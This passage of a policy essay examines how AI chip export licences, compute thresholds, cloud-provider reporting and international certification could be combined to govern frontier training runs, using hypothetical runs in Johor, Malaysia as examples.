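Another problem is that the EU's threshold does not count the computation a model uses after training, when it is serving people. A model can often solve harder problems if it produces many attempts or reasons for longer before answering. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in one system might require only 10^24 in another that uses more computation on each answer.

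Lawmakers can respond by updating the thresholds. The European Commission may change the AI Act's threshold without a new act of parliament, and SB 53 requires a California agency to review the law's definitions every year. Lawmakers can also use a threshold only to decide which models to test, then base the stricter duties on the results. The BIS rule works fairly well for computation after training, because it counts the capacity a Chinese customer rents for almost any purpose. Spreading work over many sites weakens hooks tied to one large site, whatever the work is for.

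### Who may use the chips, and how

Export rules restrict who may use chips, while safety rules govern how developers conduct a training run. An official can apply the remote-access rule by checking who owns the customer and how many chips are involved, without knowing anything about the model.

Three frontier-sized runs in Johor show how differently the two kinds of rule work.

| Run in Johor | Does the rule require a new licence? | What the rule requires of the training |
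|---|---|---|
| Yunqiao rents from a Japanese operator | Yes | Nothing |
| Larkfield rents chips already there | No | Nothing |
| An American developer uses new chips in its own data centre | No, if the supplier files monthly reports | Nothing |

If BIS approves the first run, Yunqiao may train without testing whether the model can help someone build a weapon. The American developer might have duties under California's SB 53, but those would be the same if it trained in Texas.

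Denying chips can still reduce risk. A company that cannot get enough of them cannot train the most dangerous models, and a slower rival may leave everyone more time to work on safety. But the benefit depends on how careful the developers who keep access are. The developers with the most capable models are mostly American, and the new licences barely affect them. A Chinese developer with too few chips might also use fewer for safety tests, though there is no public evidence on that.

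### Licences with safety conditions

The most direct way to join the two kinds of rule would be to put safety duties in a chip licence. Suppose the operator of Merbau's Malaysian data centre wants 50,000 new Nvidia chips. The operator is not American, so the supplier needs a licence. BIS could grant it on two conditions for any customer planning a training run above 10^26 FLOP. The customer would have to give an approved laboratory access to the model before using it widely, and report any theft of the weights within 72 hours.

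This would deal with two problems in the safety laws. Merbau would have to test a model it used only in Singapore, which the EU AI Act may not cover. It would also have to report stolen weights before anyone was hurt, which SB 53 does not require. If Merbau refused, BIS could deny the operator's next order of chips, so the operator would have good reason to write the same duties into its rental contract.

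BIS already attaches conditions to its licences for H200 sales to China, including an independent test of the chips. According to Policy Risk, the testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, no financial stake in the companies involved and no controlling Chinese owner. For the Illinois safety audit, by contrast, the developer can choose and pay its own auditor.

Chip testing is a better precedent for using an independent tester than for how to test a model. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed and be confident that it will stay the same. But a model may behave differently when it is given other tools or more training, and a tester can miss an ability by prompting the model the wrong way. BIS would need help from an organisation that knows how to test models, possibly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is in the same department, or Britain's AI Security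 Institute.

Chip sellers can also set conditions through private contracts. Teoh reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. Nvidia could, without waiting for BIS, add a duty to report incidents. Its customers would probably object, and Nvidia would earn less if they bought other chips, so it is unlikely to go far unless the law requires it.

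A condition of this kind would miss most frontier training, because chips that stay in the United States need no export licence and American companies are exempt from the new licence in Malaysia. Merbau would have to test its model while a competitor in Texas did not. BIS could reduce the difference abroad by adding safety duties to the exemption for American companies, which it already makes depend on reports, but only Congress could properly cover the Texas run.

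Foreign governments would have reason to suspect a commercial motive. The Biden administration openly wanted to keep frontier training in the United States, and Trump has threatened to tax data centres elsewhere. Merbau might also fear that its unreleased model's test results would reach an American rival. An independent laboratory outside the United States could run the tests and tell BIS only whether Merbau had met the condition, but BIS would have to trust a laboratory it did not control.

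Finally, Malaysia's parliament would have had no vote on duties that applied to work on Malaysian soil, and its government could refuse the conditions only by giving up the chips. The objection is less serious if Malaysia helps write the conditions and also receives the incident reports, since it would be the first to suffer from an attack launched from Johor.

### Reports from cloud companies

A cloud company's rental records are enough to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. If Merbau rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days, for example, even at their full 8-bit speed they could perform no more than

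5,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 7.8 million ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Without looking at Merbau's data, the operator could tell a regulator that the chips it rented to Merbau had stayed below 10^26 FLOP. For 100,000 chips, the maximum would be twenty times as high. The regulator would then ask Merbau whether it had trained one large model or run many smaller jobs.

*Beyond Training* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim to make providers of computing power identify customers doing advanced AI work. It also cites later work by Heim and colleagues, who want providers to secure the systems, keep records, help verify what customers claim and act against those who break the rules. Acting against customers is the most demanding of these tasks. A provider can cut off a customer in minutes, but it loses revenue when it does and might do so by mistake.

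Reports would work best for companies that rent chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta own a large share of their chips, so there is often no outside provider to check their figures. The regulator would have to inspect the companies' own records or compare them with their electricity use. When one developer rents from another, as Anthropic does from SpaceXAI, the provider would learn even more about a competitor's plans. A law would need to limit what the provider records and who may see it.

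Such reports are harder to extend from training to everyday use. Only a few large customers rent enough chips for a frontier run, whereas millions of people and programs send requests to a finished model. Checking those requests could reveal medical questions or business secrets. *Beyond Training* considers the privacy problem more serious for this reason, and finds that the law on monitoring use is less developed than the technology.

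### What one state can require

*Beyond Training* rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling what AI models do after training. Fifteen rely on technology that large providers already sell or use, which suggests that a state could soon require many of them from companies under its own jurisdiction. But the ratings cover only whether the basic technology exists, not whether a dishonest company could defeat it. The study's author assigned the ratings, and a second person who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

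A state acting alone can make its cloud companies keep records and restrict customers, but it cannot create a certification body with authority in several countries or make a foreign regulator accept its certificates. *Beyond Training* treats shared certification as requiring an agreement between states. This matters for a run in Malaysia, because a test that Merbau passes in Singapore is of little use if California and the EU each require their own tests.

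Even with an agreement, none of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable government that runs the model itself, because that government controls the building, the records and the people who would report a breach. Rules for cloud companies are therefore much better suited to a private developer like Merbau than to a secret state project.

### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) an international organisation to certify countries. It would set minimum standards for overseeing AI and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. Certified countries would block imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell advanced chips to those countries.

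If Malaysia joined, its own regulator would supervise the site where Merbau trains. Auditors from the organisation would examine the regulator's powers, staff and past decisions. They would not normally need to inspect Merbau or read its code, which makes the plan easier for a government to accept than foreign inspectors in its data centres. The plan covers only civilian AI, not military projects.

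The trade rules would give Malaysia a stronger reason to be strict, even at the risk of driving Merbau away. Under certification, Malaysia could lose its supply of chips for every customer if its law were weak, so keeping the rest of the industry would be worth losing Merbau.

Aviation already works in a similar way. The United States checks whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards. It downgraded Malaysia in 2019, and until 2022 Malaysian airlines could not add flights to the United States, however safe an individual airline was. In finance, an international task force publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Kida and Paetzold, in research for the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that a listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. That gives countries a strong incentive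 to stay off the list, although other problems that frighten investors may explain part of the drop in some countries.

AI would be harder to certify than aircraft. Aviation authorities learned what makes flying safer from decades of accidents, while experts still disagree on how to test a frontier model. Import bans would also be hard to apply, because companies now use AI to write software, design parts and answer customers. A workable ban would have to cover a short list of products, such as access to frontier models, rather than everything AI helped to make.

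The grey list has also drawn complaints about sovereignty. About 40 members set standards that the task force applies to some 200 jurisdictions, most of which had no vote. Malaysia would have a similar complaint if the United States, the EU and Japan wrote AI standards that it could only accept. Giving host states seats in the organisation would help, though they might use their votes to keep the standards low.

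The United States would have unusual power in such a system because American companies design most of the chips. It would share some of that power with Taiwan, which makes them, and the Netherlands, which supplies essential chipmaking machines. A published standard and an independent auditor would still constrain Washington more than the present rule, which lets it add a country to the licence list on its own. But Washington might support the auditor's decisions only when they suited American companies.

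It is also unclear whether the United States would qualify. It has the most frontier training but no federal law like SB 53, and state laws cover only part of the gap. Nobody could withhold Nvidia's chips from the United States, where Nvidia is headquartered, so the certified countries would have to restrict American AI products in their own markets instead. The EU is large enough for that threat to matter, but its companies would have to give up some of the world's best models until Congress acted.
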